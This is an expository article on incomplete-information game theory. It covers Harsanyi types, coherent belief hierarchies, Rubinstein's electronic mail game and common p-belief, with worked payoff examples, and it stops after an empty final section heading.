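# Infinite chains of belief and cooperation in games with private information

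## Private information and the chain of beliefs it creates, 1967 to 1985

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each person's result depends on what other people choose. A game has private information, or "incomplete information", when one player knows something relevant to the outcome and another does not. For example, a firm knows its own costs but not its rival's, and a bidder knows how much she values a painting but not how much the other bidders do. A player has to guess the hidden fact. Because the other player is guessing too, she also has to guess his guess, then his guess about hers, and so on, with no obvious place to stop. A doubt far along this series may keep two people from cooperating even when both would gain from it.

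In 1967, the economist John Harsanyi found a way to write down the whole infinite series of players' beliefs about each other's beliefs. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1985 that his method can describe every coherent series of this kind.

### Cooperation when nothing is hidden

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players, here Ann and Bob, each choose to cooperate or to defect without seeing the other's choice. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell:

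| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Ann defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ann gets 1 more by defecting whatever Bob does, and the same is true for Bob. If they play once, both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

Now let them play round after round without end. How much the future counts depends on a player's *discount factor* λ, a number from 0 up to (but not including) 1 that gives the weight she puts on the next round relative to this one. A payoff of 1 is worth λ if it comes next round, λ² if it comes the round after, and so on. Suppose both players follow *grim trigger*: cooperate until the other defects once, then defect for ever. If Ann goes on cooperating she gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3 + 3λ + 3λ² + … = 3/(1−λ). If she defects she gets 4 at once. From then on Bob defects, the best she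 can do is defect as well, and she gets 1 in every later round, so her total is 4 + λ/(1−λ). Cooperating is at least as good when

3/(1−λ) ≥ 4 + λ/(1−λ).

Multiplying through by 1−λ gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3λ, or λ ≥ 1/3. With λ = 1/2, cooperation is worth 6 and defection 5. With λ = 1/4, cooperation is worth 4 and defection 4⅓, so Ann defects. A player is called patient here if their discount factor is at least 1/3. A milder punishment gives the same threshold. Maor and Solan (2018) note in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* that tit-for-tat, in which each player copies the other's last move, also deters defection when the discount factor is at least 1/3. Patience does not guarantee cooperation, because if Bob always defects, Ann can do no better than to always defect too, however patient she is.

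The calculation assumed that Ann could count on Bob to cooperate. She can if his patience and her own are *common knowledge*, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. This is a much stronger condition than both knowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which each student has privately heard that the teacher will be late. They all know it, but each may think she is the only one until somebody says it aloud.

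The difference can change what people do. For example, suppose exactly two diners at a picnic have sauce on their faces, and nobody can see her own face. The cook announces that at least one face is dirty and says he will ring a bell repeatedly until the dirty diners have wiped their faces. Everyone already knew this, since each of the two can see the other. But after the announcement, each can reason that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen only clean faces and wiped at the first ring. Neither does, so both wipe at the second ring. Without the announcement, neither could have begun to reason this way.

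### Hiding each player's patience

Suppose each player knows their own discount factor but not the other's. To keep the choice simple, each player either follows grim trigger or always defects, the two courses of action that Maor and Solan study.

Being patient is no longer enough for Ann. Say her discount factor is 1/2. If she follows grim trigger and Bob does too, she gets 6. If Bob turns out to be a defector, she gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each round after that, worth 1 in all. Defecting from the start would have brought her 5 against a cooperative Bob and 2 against a defecting one. So cooperation gains her 1 if he cooperates and loses her 1 if he does not, and she will risk it only if she thinks the chance of his cooperating is at least one half. (The required chance changes with her patience, and Maor and Solan built that fact into a theorem that puts three conditions in place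 of the endless list below.)

What would make Bob's cooperation that likely? He has the same problem she has. For Ann to cooperate, then, all of this must hold:

1. Ann is patient.
2. Ann thinks it likely enough that Bob is patient.
3. Ann thinks it likely enough that Bob thinks it likely enough that Ann is patient.
4. Ann thinks it likely enough that Bob thinks it likely enough that Ann thinks it likely enough that Bob is patient.

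The list goes on forever, and there is a matching one for Bob. The early items do not imply the later ones. Even if Ann and Bob are both patient, and each is quite sure that the other is, Ann may suspect that Bob thinks she is impatient. In that case she expects him to defect, so she defects first.

Maor and Solan point out that patient players cannot always signal their patience by cooperating in the first round and carrying on only if both have done so. A patient player who thinks the other is probably impatient does better by defecting straight away, because she loses 1 by cooperating whenever the other defects. For the signal to work, the players therefore need the right beliefs before the first move.

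### Harsanyi's answer

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, attributed the theory's slow progress until then to an "infinite regress in reciprocal expectations." In these games, players do not know each other's payoff functions. Player 1's first-order expectation concerns player 2's payoffs; her second-order expectation concerns player 2's first-order expectation about her own payoffs; her third-order expectation concerns player 2's second-order one. Each expectation above the first order is a probability distribution over the other player's possible distributions one level below. With more than two players, the number of expectations also grows quickly at each level, since each of n players has n − 1 first-order expectations and (n − 1)² second-order ones. Uncertainty about another player's patience is a case of not knowing her payoff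 function, because her discount factor is part of how she values a stream of payoffs.

Harsanyi's method also handles other kinds of ignorance. For example, if Ann does not know whether Bob can make a certain move, Harsanyi assumes that he can but leaves her unsure whether its payoff to him is so low that he would never make it.

Harsanyi avoided the regress by replacing the game with another that he argued was equivalent. In his example, two firms compete on price, and neither knows its rival's costs or finances, or how much its rival has found out about it. In the substitute game, a lottery held before anyone moves determines each firm's costs and finances, as well as what each firm learns about its rival. Both firms know the odds, but each sees only the part of the result that concerns itself, much as card players know the deck and the rules but can't see each other's hands. Game theorists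 call this complete but imperfect information, and they already had methods for analyzing it in 1967.

Harsanyi called what a player sees of the lottery's result his *type*. It covers everything he privately knows, including his payoffs, his patience and his beliefs about the other players. One can picture the lottery as drawing Ann and Bob at random from two populations of possible Anns and possible Bobs. Including beliefs in the type gets rid of the regress. Ann assigns a probability to each type Bob may be. Each of those types comes with beliefs about Ann, so she also has beliefs about Bob's beliefs. The Anns he has in mind come with beliefs of their own, so she has beliefs at the next order too. A player's type therefore determines his whole *belief hierarchy*, which consists of his beliefs about the facts, about the other's beliefs, about the other's beliefs about his own, and so on.

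In the lottery, each player is assumed to start from the same distribution, the *common prior*, and condition on what he has learned. Two players can then disagree only because they have different information. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III*, Harsanyi proved that a common prior is essentially unique if it exists. It need not exist, and he extended the theory to games without one. In *Epistemic Game Theory*, Siniscalchi (2007) gives an example in which one type of player 2 assigns probability 1/2 to a type of player 1 who is certain that she is not facing him. No single distribution that gives this type of player 2 a positive probability can produce both beliefs. The set of types is still valid, so types do not require a common prior, although Harsanyi introduced the two ideas together.

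### The vocabulary in exact form

A *state of the world* is a full description of the facts and every player's beliefs. An *event* is a set of states. For example, "Ann is patient" is the set of states in which her discount factor is at least 1/3. At each state ω, player i assigns every event E a probability P_i(E | ω). Maor and Solan require that each player be certain of his own beliefs and discount factor. A player's type at ω then corresponds to the set of states he cannot tell apart from ω, which are those where he has the same beliefs.

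If K(E) is the set of states in which every player knows E, then K(K(E)) is the set of states in which everyone knows that everyone knows E. E is common knowledge in the states that belong to all of the sets K(E), K(K(E)), K(K(K(E))) and so on.

In a game with types, a strategy is a plan for every type a player might be, including the types he knows he is not. The plan has to cover them all because Bob does not know Ann's type. His choice depends on what each of her possible types would do, and Ann has to take that into account when she makes her own. A *Bayesian equilibrium* is a strategy for each player such that no type of any player would gain by changing what he does, given his beliefs.

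Equilibrium assumes that players predict each other's plans correctly. Rationalizability, a weaker notion that B. Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce proposed independently in 1984, drops this assumption. An action is *rationalizable* if it remains after we remove every action that is not a best reply to any belief, then every action that is not a best reply to any belief about the remaining actions, and so on until no more can be removed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) connects this idea to the chain of beliefs. If players are rational, and all believe this, and all believe that all believe it, and so on, then they choose only rationalizable actions.

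### Two types for each player

Suppose that each player is either patient, with λ = 1/2, or impatient, with λ = 1/4, and that the common prior is:

| | Bob patient | Bob impatient |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann patient** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Ann impatient** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A player's *confidence*, or first-order belief, is the probability he or she assigns to the other player being patient. If Ann is patient, only the top row of the table is possible, so her confidence is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If she is impatient, it is 0.2. The table is symmetric, so the same figures hold for Bob.

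Her second-order belief is about Bob's confidence. A patient Ann assigns probability 0.8 to a patient Bob, whose confidence is 0.8, and probability 0.2 to an impatient Bob, whose confidence is 0.2. Her third-order belief is about what Bob thinks her confidence is. She assigns probability 0.8 to facing a Bob who puts 0.8 on her confidence being 0.8 and 0.2 on its being 0.2, and probability 0.2 to facing a Bob who reverses those weights. Even her hundredth-order belief can be worked out this way from the numbers in the table. Siniscalchi uses the same procedure to derive belief hierarchies from types.

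Let patient types follow grim trigger and impatient types always defect. A patient Ann expects 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5 from grim trigger and 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4 from defecting. An impatient Ann does better by defecting whatever Bob does. The plan is a Bayesian equilibrium, and two patient players cooperate for ever. (It is also an equilibrium for every type to defect.)

Now change the prior:

| | Bob patient | Bob impatient |
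|---|---|---|
| **Ann patient** | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| **Ann impatient** | 0.56 | 0.14 |

A patient Ann has the same discount factor as before, and her confidence is again 0.24/0.30 = 0.8. But Bob's confidence is now 0.3 whether he is patient (0.24/0.80) or impatient. He needs at least one half to cooperate, so he defects even when he is patient. Ann can work this out, so she defects too. Her first-order belief about Bob's patience is unchanged, and her beliefs differ only from the second order upwards. The second-order change is enough to make her defect, because she is now certain that Bob's confidence is 0.3.

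Repeated removal shows the same result step by step. The first round removes grim trigger for the impatient types, who never find it worthwhile. The second removes it for the patient Bob, because he now believes Ann will cooperate with probability at most 0.3. The third removes it for the patient Ann, because no type of Bob might still cooperate. Under the first table, grim trigger is never removed for the patient types. *Strategic Type Spaces* (2026) uses this observation to describe types by the round in which each action is removed.

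Maor and Solan observe that a belief at a higher order can make cooperation break down in the same way, so using types does not shorten the chain of beliefs. Types do make the chain easier to write down and an equilibrium easy to check, with one comparison for each type. Ann still has to hold suitable beliefs at every order, and four numbers in a table are enough only because they determine all of those beliefs.

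The philosopher David Lewis worried about whether anyone can hold infinitely many beliefs in *Convention* (1969), where he named common knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he separated what people actually believe from what they have reason to believe, and looked for a few conditions that would generate the whole series of reasons. On his account, Ann need not have thought about the hundredth order of belief, as long as she would have reason for the right belief if she considered it.

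### A space with room for every hierarchy

Harsanyi showed that types generate hierarchies of beliefs, but he left open whether every sensible hierarchy comes from some type. If some do not, a theorem proved with types may implicitly exclude beliefs that real players could hold.

To define "sensible", let S be the set of possible facts, for instance all pairs of discount factors. A first-order belief is a probability distribution over S. A second-order belief is a joint distribution over facts and the other player's first-order beliefs. It has to be joint because Bob will defect unless he is both patient and confident, so Ann needs the probability that he is both. She could not work this out from knowing only that each has a probability of one half, because the two might always occur together or never.

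The second-order belief also contains probabilities for the facts alone, and those must agree with the first-order belief. Ann cannot assign probability 0.8 to Bob being patient at one level and 0.6 at the next. A hierarchy is *coherent* if every level agrees with the one below in this way.

Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*, built a space of types that contains every coherent hierarchy. (There were earlier constructions, by Armbruster and Böge and by Böge and Eisele, both from 1979.) Siniscalchi explains the result through a later proof by Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel, which has two steps. A coherent hierarchy amounts to a belief about the facts and the other player's hierarchy. That still allows a player who is coherent herself but suspects that the other is not, so the second step keeps only players who are certain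 of the other's coherence, certain that he is certain of hers, and so on. For two players who are uncertain about the same facts, what remains is a set T with the property that

T ≅ Δ(S × T),

where Δ means "the set of probability distributions over". Each type in T is a belief about the facts and the other player's type, and every such belief is a type in T. The definition looks circular, but the construction shows that a set like this exists. Any smaller collection of types, such as either of the tables above, has a copy inside it.

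Mertens and Zamir's construction relied on topological assumptions about the set of facts. Heifetz and Samet (1996), in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, proved that a universal space exists without those assumptions, though a coherent hierarchy of beliefs may then not correspond to any type. If a model describes what players know, without probabilities, no universal space of this kind exists. *Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* (2025) extends the construction to large populations, in which a player has beliefs about how beliefs are distributed among everyone else.

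So reasoning with types in general doesn't restrict what the players can believe, but using a particular small table does, because it rules out everything not in it. In the first example, Bob's confidence is either 0.8 or 0.2, Ann is certain of that, and Bob is certain that she is certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such restrictions substantive assumptions, and every finite model involves some.

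Using the universal space would avoid them, but hardly anyone can calculate with it. *Data as Commodity* (2025) calls it "the correct general answer" and "useless for computation", since its second level already consists of distributions over a continuum and its third of distributions over those. Mertens and Zamir partly eased this difficulty by proving that a game with finitely many states can approximate any game of this sort. But the approximation is in the players' beliefs, and two games with nearly the same beliefs may still have very different equilibria.

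## The e-mail game: why a long finite chain can fail, 1984 to 1989

The best-known case of two games with nearly the same beliefs and very different equilibria began as a problem about computers, which Jim Gray formalized in 1978 as the coordinated attack problem. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills above a valley that the enemy holds. They win if both attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone loses. Their generals, Ann and Bob, can communicate only through a messenger, who needs an hour to cross the valley and may be captured on the way. Neither general will attack without being sure the other will too. If the messenger happens to get through every time, how long will it take them to arrange an attack?

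Ann and Bob will never manage to coordinate an attack if their messages can get lost. Halpern and Moses (1990) traced the reason to a lack of common knowledge in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, first presented in 1984. Suppose Ann sends Bob a message to attack at dawn. She can't tell whether it arrived, so she needs a confirmation from Bob. Bob knows that she won't attack without his confirmation, so he needs to hear that it arrived, and so on.

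To prove that no plan works, suppose that one does, and that it leads to an attack after some number of delivered messages. Whoever sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan never lets one general attack alone, the other must attack even if that message is lost, so one fewer message would be enough. Repeating the argument brings the number down to zero, which is impossible because Bob would have to attack without ever having heard of the attack.

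Halpern and Moses proved that under any plan that works, the generals have common knowledge of the attack whenever they attack, and that unreliable messages cannot create common knowledge of anything. In the picnic example, it would have been enough for everybody to know that everybody knew about the dirty faces, but no finite number of such steps is enough for the attack.

Even reliable messages may not create common knowledge. Suppose every message arrives, either at once or after exactly one second. Ann has to wait one second to be sure that Bob has her message. Bob doesn't know which delay occurred, so for all he knows, she sent it just as he received it and is still waiting. Each further "she knows that he knows" takes another second, so they would never reach common knowledge. They would reach it after one second if the delay were always exactly one second, or if Ann wrote the time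 of sending on the message and both could see the same clock. Strictly speaking, even the cook's announcement at the picnic doesn't create common knowledge, because the diners may take it in at slightly different moments. Halpern and Moses concluded that only exactly simultaneous action requires common knowledge, and that much practical coordination needs less.

They also noted that the generals can attack if they accept a small risk, since some plans make it very likely that if one attacks, the other does too. Varghese and Lynch later designed such a plan for computers that exchange messages for R rounds. One computer rolls a die with R sides and passes on the result. Each computer acts only if its order of knowledge has reached the number rolled. Their orders differ by at most one, so at most one result of the roll can make them act differently. The chance of disagreement is therefore at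 most 1/R, as long as the loss of messages does not depend on the roll. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, proved that no plan can do better.

Computers follow the plan their programmers give them, but generals who choose for themselves will follow a plan only if it is in their interest at every point, which is much harder to arrange.

### Rubinstein's game

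Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, replaced the demand for certainty with probabilities and payoffs. The version here is from Strzalecki (2014), in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*. The enemy is strong or weak with probability 1/2 each, and only Ann learns which. Against a weak enemy the payoffs, with Ann's first, are:

| | Bob attacks | Bob holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann attacks** | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
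| **Ann holds back** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

Against a strong enemy, anyone who attacks gets −2 whatever the other does, and anyone who holds back gets 0.

Ann's computer automatically sends Bob's a message if and only if the enemy is weak. Bob's computer confirms it, Ann's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a probability ε of getting lost, and the exchange stops at the first loss. The generals cannot influence the exchange. Each sees only how many messages his or her own computer has sent, and then decides whether to attack. When the enemy is weak, the computers send 1/ε messages on average, or a hundred if one message in a hundred gets lost.

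If the generals had common knowledge that the enemy was weak, attacking together and holding back together would both be equilibria. A general who thinks the other will attack with probability p expects a payoff of p − 2(1−p) from attacking, which is at least zero only if p is at least 2/3.

### What a missing reply means

The possible outcomes of the exchange begin as follows:

| Messages sent | What happened | Probability |
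|---|---|---|
| 0 | The enemy is strong | 1/2 |
| 1 | Ann's first message failed | ε/2 |
| 2 | Bob's first confirmation failed | (1−ε)ε/2 |
| 3 | Ann's second message failed | (1−ε)²ε/2 |
| 4 | Bob's second confirmation failed | (1−ε)³ε/2 |

Bob receives nothing in either of the first two rows, so he cannot tell them apart. By Bayes' rule, he then assigns probability (1/2)/(1/2 + ε/2) = 1/(1+ε) to the enemy being strong.

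Ann cannot tell the second row from the third. In both, her computer has sent one message and had no reply. The probability that her own message failed is

(ε/2) / (ε/2 + (1−ε)ε/2) = 1/(2−ε).

This probability is always more than one half, because Bob's confirmation could fail only if her message had arrived. With ε = 0.1 it is about 0.53, and with ε = 0.001 it is 0.50025. Later in the exchange, the probabilities of the two failures are smaller by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. A general who has sent a message and received no reply therefore always thinks it more likely than not that the message never arrived.

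### From zero messages upward

1. If the enemy is strong, Ann holds back, because attacking costs her 2 whatever Bob does.
2. If Bob has received nothing, the enemy is probably strong. Even if he could count on Ann to attack a weak enemy, he would lose by attacking, so he holds back.
3. If Ann has sent one message and had no reply, the probability that Bob received nothing is 1/(2−ε). In that case he holds back, by step 2. The chance that he attacks is therefore less than one half. She needs two thirds, so she holds back.
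4. If Bob has sent one confirmation and had no reply, it probably failed. Ann is then in the position described in step 3 and holds back, so Bob holds back too.

The same argument applies to Ann's second message, Bob's second confirmation and every later message. However many messages a general has received, the other has probably received too few to attack. The result holds even without assuming equilibrium. Strzalecki states that holding back is the only rationalizable action for both generals, regardless of how many messages they exchange.

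Making the messages more reliable doesn't help. The players could attack together if ε were 0, but they never do if ε is even slightly above zero.

The argument depends on the loss from attacking alone being larger than the gain from attacking together, which puts the required probability above one half. If the loss were only 0.5, Ann would need a probability of 1/3, and with ε = 0.1 she would still think there was a 0.47 chance that Bob had her message. There would then be an equilibrium in which she attacks whenever the enemy is weak and Bob attacks whenever he hears from her.

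Cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can fail in the same way. Suppose Bob is known to be patient, Ann is patient or impatient with equal probability, and the computers exchange messages only if she is patient. If both have a discount factor of 1/2 when patient, each will cooperate only if the other is at least 50% likely to cooperate. When a message gets no reply, the probability that it arrived is (1−ε)/(2−ε), just below one half, so neither player ever cooperates. More patient players, who gain more from cooperation than they risk, could cooperate if the messages were reliable enough.

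Rubinstein's original payoffs were slightly different. Strzalecki notes that under them, attacking a strong enemy together was also an equilibrium, though a worse one for both players. Strzalecki's version removes any reason for Ann to attack a strong enemy, which simplifies the argument.

### Three messages

Suppose the computers send three messages and the third fails. Ann has had one reply, and Bob has had one message but no answer to his confirmation. Then:

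- Ann and Bob both know that the enemy is weak.
- Ann knows that Bob knows it, and Bob knows that Ann knows it.
- Ann knows that Bob knows that Ann knows it.
- Bob does not know that Ann knows that Bob knows it.

The last item fails because Bob can't tell whether his confirmation arrived. If it didn't, Ann can't rule out that he never got her first message. Bob's knowledge therefore first fails at the third order, and Ann's at the fourth.

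Each delivered message adds one order at which both generals have the required knowledge, so a hundred deliveries give a hundred orders. This is further from common knowledge than it seems, because at the first order that fails, a general always assigns a probability just below one half to the missing piece. Extra messages move this doubt further along the chain without reducing it. This is why common p-belief measures closeness to common knowledge by the probabilities in the chain instead of its length.

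### Rubinstein's doubts

Rubinstein called the example paradoxical because he found it hard to believe that real generals would hold back after a long exchange. He compared it to the Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a fixed number of times. There, both players defect in the last round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. He suspected that such results seem wrong because the theory uses mathematical induction, while "human beings do not use mathematical induction when reasoning." He asked for a systematic explanation, and Strzalecki offered one in which players reason through only a limited number of steps.

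His doubt is more convincing for long exchanges than for short ones. It is easy to imagine Ann holding back when her only message went unanswered, because she only has to consider what Bob would do if he had heard nothing. After a hundred messages, she would have to apply the same reasoning to every shorter exchange and trust that Bob had done the same.

### Better off with fewer confirmations

Now suppose the exchange also stops once the computers have sent a maximum number of messages. If the maximum is one, Ann can attack whenever the enemy is weak, and Bob can attack whenever he receives her message. With ε = 0.1, Ann thinks Bob will attack with probability 0.9, which is above the two thirds she needs.

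Allowing Bob's computer to confirm ruins this plan. If no confirmation comes, Ann now thinks that her message probably failed, so she will attack only if she gets one. The same thing happens with every confirmation added, and as De Jaegher (2015), in *Beneficial Long Communication in the Multi-Player Electronic Mail Game*, explains, two players act together only if every available message arrives. With ε = 0.1 and a weak enemy, the equilibrium with attacks gives these results:

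| Maximum number of messages | Chance that both attack | Ann's expected payoff | Bob's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| No maximum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bob does best with no confirmation and Ann with one. *Three is a crowd* (De Jaegher and Rosenkranz, 2009) reports that the economist John Geanakoplos concluded from this in 1992 that it can make sense for fighter pilots to have a rule of confirming each message once and never confirming a confirmation.

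De Jaegher and Rosenkranz also describe a 2001 model by Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson in which players choose whether to send messages. Sending a message and attending to one both lower a player's payoff. The model has good equilibria with at most one confirmation, but players can still get stuck in an equilibrium where each insists on a long exchange because the other does.

The result also depends on both players' messages being equally likely to get lost. Dimitri showed in 2004 that the players can act together if one's messages are more reliable than the other's. Suppose Ann's messages fail 1% of the time and Bob's 10%. When Ann gets no reply, the chance that her own message failed is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1), or about 9%. She can infer that Bob's confirmation was probably lost and attack anyway, and Bob can attack as soon as he hears from her.

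### Larger groups

Morris (2001) found in *Faulty Communication* that Rubinstein's conclusion still holds with more realistic message timing and more players. De Jaegher (2007) describes Morris's model for larger groups in *Communication Networks in the N-Player Electronic Mail Game*. In that model, a random few players learn the facts, another random few then probably learn what the first few found out, and so on without end. Under certain conditions, the group never acts.

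*Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* gives a short proof for a population so large that no single member matters. The players stand around a circle. If the attack is worthwhile, a signal travels around it, possibly many times, until it stops at a random moment. Suppose that players who have heard nothing hold back, but that some others attack. Consider the earliest point at which a player who receives the signal would attack. The only others who might attack are those the signal reaches during the next lap. The signal is more likely to stop early in that lap than late, so she expects it to reach less than half of the population. That is too few if the loss from attacking alone exceeds the gain from attacking together. She would therefore hold back, which contradicts the assumption that she attacks, so nobody attacks.

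Larger groups can do better when news travels by several routes. De Jaegher's 2007 paper considers three players and two rounds of messages. In the first round the informed player writes to the other two, and in the second each of them forwards what he received to both others. If acting alone is costly enough, there is an equilibrium in which each player acts after receiving any one message. The loss of a single message then cannot stop the group. For instance, if the informed player's message to one of the others is lost, that player still hears the news from the third.

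In a group, more checking can therefore help rather than harm. De Jaegher showed in 2015 that when players insist on only a few of the possible confirmations, an extra round of messages adds a confirmation that has to arrive but also adds backup routes, and the backup routes can matter more. Coles and Shorrer (2012), in *Correlation in the Multiplayer Electronic Mail Game*, also found that if messages tend to fail together, a player who misses one can infer more about what the others received, and the group can agree to act after some minimum number of confirmations.

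More routes also give a group more ways to communicate badly. De Jaegher and Rosenkranz compare two arrangements for N players who choose whether to send messages. If the informed player writes to everyone separately and waits for all the replies, 2(N−1) messages have to arrive, or 18 for ten players. If the players instead pass the news along a line and back to her, only N messages have to arrive, or 10 for ten players. Yet a group using the first arrangement may be unable to switch to the second. If the informed player writes only to the first person in the line, he receives the same message as before and cannot see that she has stopped writing to the others. De Jaegher and Rosenkranz conclude that large groups need formal rules about who talks to whom and when.

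## Common p-belief: one self-supporting event in place of the chain, 1989 to 1999

After a hundred delivered messages, Ann and Bob have a hundred orders of knowledge and still hold back, so a long finite chain is a poor substitute for common knowledge. In 1989, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a different substitute, which keeps all of the infinitely many links but weakens each one from "knows" to, say, "thinks at least 95% likely". *Relaxing Common Belief for Social Networks* (2020) explains that weakening common knowledge in this way leaves players' behavior approximately unchanged, which shortening the chain does not guarantee.

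Nobody can check an infinite chain of less-than-certain beliefs one by one. Monderer and Samet also showed that a single self-supporting event can replace the chain.

### Believing with probability p

A player *p-believes* an event E at a state ω if he assigns it a probability of at least p there. For player i, this happens in the states

B_i^p(E) = {ω : P_i(E | ω) ≥ p}.

Let B^p(E) be the set of states where both players p-believe E. The event is *common p-belief* at ω if ω lies in B^p(E), if both players also p-believe B^p(E) there, and if the same holds at every further order. In symbols, ω has to belong to

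C^p(E) = B^p(E) ∩ B^p(B^p(E)) ∩ B^p(B^p(B^p(E))) ∩ …

With p = 1 this is common knowledge, apart from complications about events of probability zero.

An event F is *p-evident* if both players p-believe it whenever it occurs, that is, if F ⊆ B^p(F). Suppose Ann and Bob are in different rooms, and if either hears a bang, they think it at least 95% likely that the other heard it too. Then "both heard the bang" is a 0.95-evident event.

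Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, proved that E is common p-belief at ω exactly when there is a p-evident event F with

ω ∈ F ⊆ B^p(E).

In words, F has occurred, and whenever F occurs, both players p-believe E. In the house, F is "both heard the bang" and E is "there was a bang". Anyone who heard the bang is certain there was one, so E is common 0.95-belief whenever both players heard it. Robert Aumann found the corresponding result for common knowledge in 1976.

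### The proof

The proof uses two facts about probabilities. If one event implies another, a player who p-believes the first also p-believes the second. If a player p-believes every event in a shrinking sequence, he p-believes that all of them occur, because the probability of their intersection is the limit of their probabilities.

Suppose first that a p-evident event F contains ω and lies inside B^p(E). Whenever F occurs, both players p-believe F. Since F implies B^p(E), they also p-believe B^p(E), so F lies inside B^p(B^p(E)). Repeating this step shows that F lies inside every later set in the chain. So ω is in every set in the chain, and E is common p-belief at ω.

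Now suppose that E is common p-belief at ω. Then C^p(E) is a suitable F. It contains ω and lies inside B^p(E), the first set of the chain. Each set in the chain contains the next, because a player is certain of his own beliefs and so cannot p-believe that both players p-believe E unless he p-believes E himself. At any state in C^p(E), both players p-believe every set in the chain, because each later set is the event that both p-believe the one before it. By the second fact, they also p-believe the intersection of these sets, which is C^p(E), so C^p(E) is p-evident.

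The first half of the proof shows why one event can replace the infinite chain of beliefs. If both players p-believe F whenever it occurs, the same comparison of probabilities yields every higher order of belief.

### A finite check

In the two tables of patient and impatient types, a patient player must assign probability at least one half to the other cooperating in order to cooperate. Under the first table, a patient Ann assigns probability 0.8 to Bob being patient, and a patient Bob does the same for her. So "both are patient" is 0.8-evident, and comparing each player's 0.8 with one half settles all the infinitely many orders of belief. Under the second table, a patient Ann still assigns 0.8 to Bob being patient, but a patient Bob assigns only 0.3 to Ann being patient. Bob therefore never ½-believes that both are patient, and the chain fails at the first order of belief.

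With finitely many states, one can also find F mechanically. One starts with B^p(E), keeps only the states where both players p-believe the current set, and repeats. Each round either removes at least one state or changes nothing, in which case the process is finished and the remaining set is C^p(E). *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (2016) points out that a finite set of states then represents common p-belief without an infinite hierarchy. With infinitely many states, the search may never end, but anyone who can guess the right F can still check it.

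The method also works with more than two players. *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (2026) studies people who need to coordinate only with their neighbours in a network. The relevant chain of beliefs runs from neighbour to neighbour, and a similar self-supporting event can replace it.

### The e-mail game in one step

In the e-mail game, state n is the one in which the computers sent n messages. Ann cannot tell state 1 from 2, or 3 from 4, and Bob cannot tell 0 from 1, or 2 from 3. The enemy is weak in every state except 0.

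For p of at least one half, "the enemy is weak" is never common p-belief. If it were, there would be a p-evident event F in which both generals p-believe that the enemy is weak. Let n be the lowest-numbered state in F. Then n is at least 2, because Ann knows in state 0 that the enemy is strong, and Bob, who has heard nothing in state 1, thinks the enemy is probably strong. One of the generals therefore cannot tell n from n − 1, and assigns n a probability of (1−ε)/(2−ε), the chance that an unanswered message arrived. Since n − 1 is outside F, this is also the probability that the general assigns to F. It is below one half, so F is not p-evident, which contradicts the assumption. Oyama (2018), in *Review on Common Beliefs*, uses the game to show that an event can be almost certain and yet never common p-belief.

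Rubinstein's argument starts at zero messages and proceeds one message at a time. With common p-belief, we need only look at the lowest state of any event that might support an attack.

The failure can occur without messages. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *Common p-Belief*, extended the theorem to signals that vary continuously and gave an example in which two people each read a position on a circle of length 1. Each reading is uniformly distributed within ε of the other. The event is that both readings lie outside a certain interval. Someone whose reading is just outside the interval thinks the other's reading is almost as likely to be inside it as outside. With p = 0.6 and ε = 0.01, each further order of belief excludes another strip of width 0.002 on either side of the interval, so the whole circle is excluded within 250 orders. If ε is zero, the two readings always agree, and every event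 is common p-belief whenever it occurs.

### Lowering the loss

In the e-mail game, the available probability, (1−ε)/(2−ε), is just below one half, so a small change in the payoffs can make a large difference.

Suppose a general who attacks alone loses 0.9 instead of 2, and one message in twenty gets lost. An attack is now worthwhile if p − 0.9(1−p) ≥ 0, so p must be at least 0.9/1.9, or about 0.474. The available probability is 0.95/1.95, or about 0.487.

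Let F be the event that Bob has received at least one message, which comprises state 2 and every state above it. In state 2, Ann assigns F a probability of 0.487 and Bob is certain of it. In every higher state, both are certain. So F is 0.474-evident, and the enemy is weak throughout F. There is an equilibrium in which Ann attacks whenever the enemy is weak and Bob attacks whenever he has heard from her. If Ann has had no reply, her expected payoff from attacking is 0.487 − 0.9 × 0.513, or about 0.03. This small gain is enough for them to attack a weak enemy together 95% of the time instead of never.

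More generally, if the loss from attacking alone is L, the required probability is L/(1+L), which equals the available probability when L = 1 − ε. As long as fewer than half of the messages get lost, the generals can therefore attack if L is at most 1 − ε, but not if it is larger. This means that they can attack with any loss below 1 if the messages are reliable enough, but with a loss of 1 or more they can attack only if messages never get lost.

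### What common p-belief guarantees

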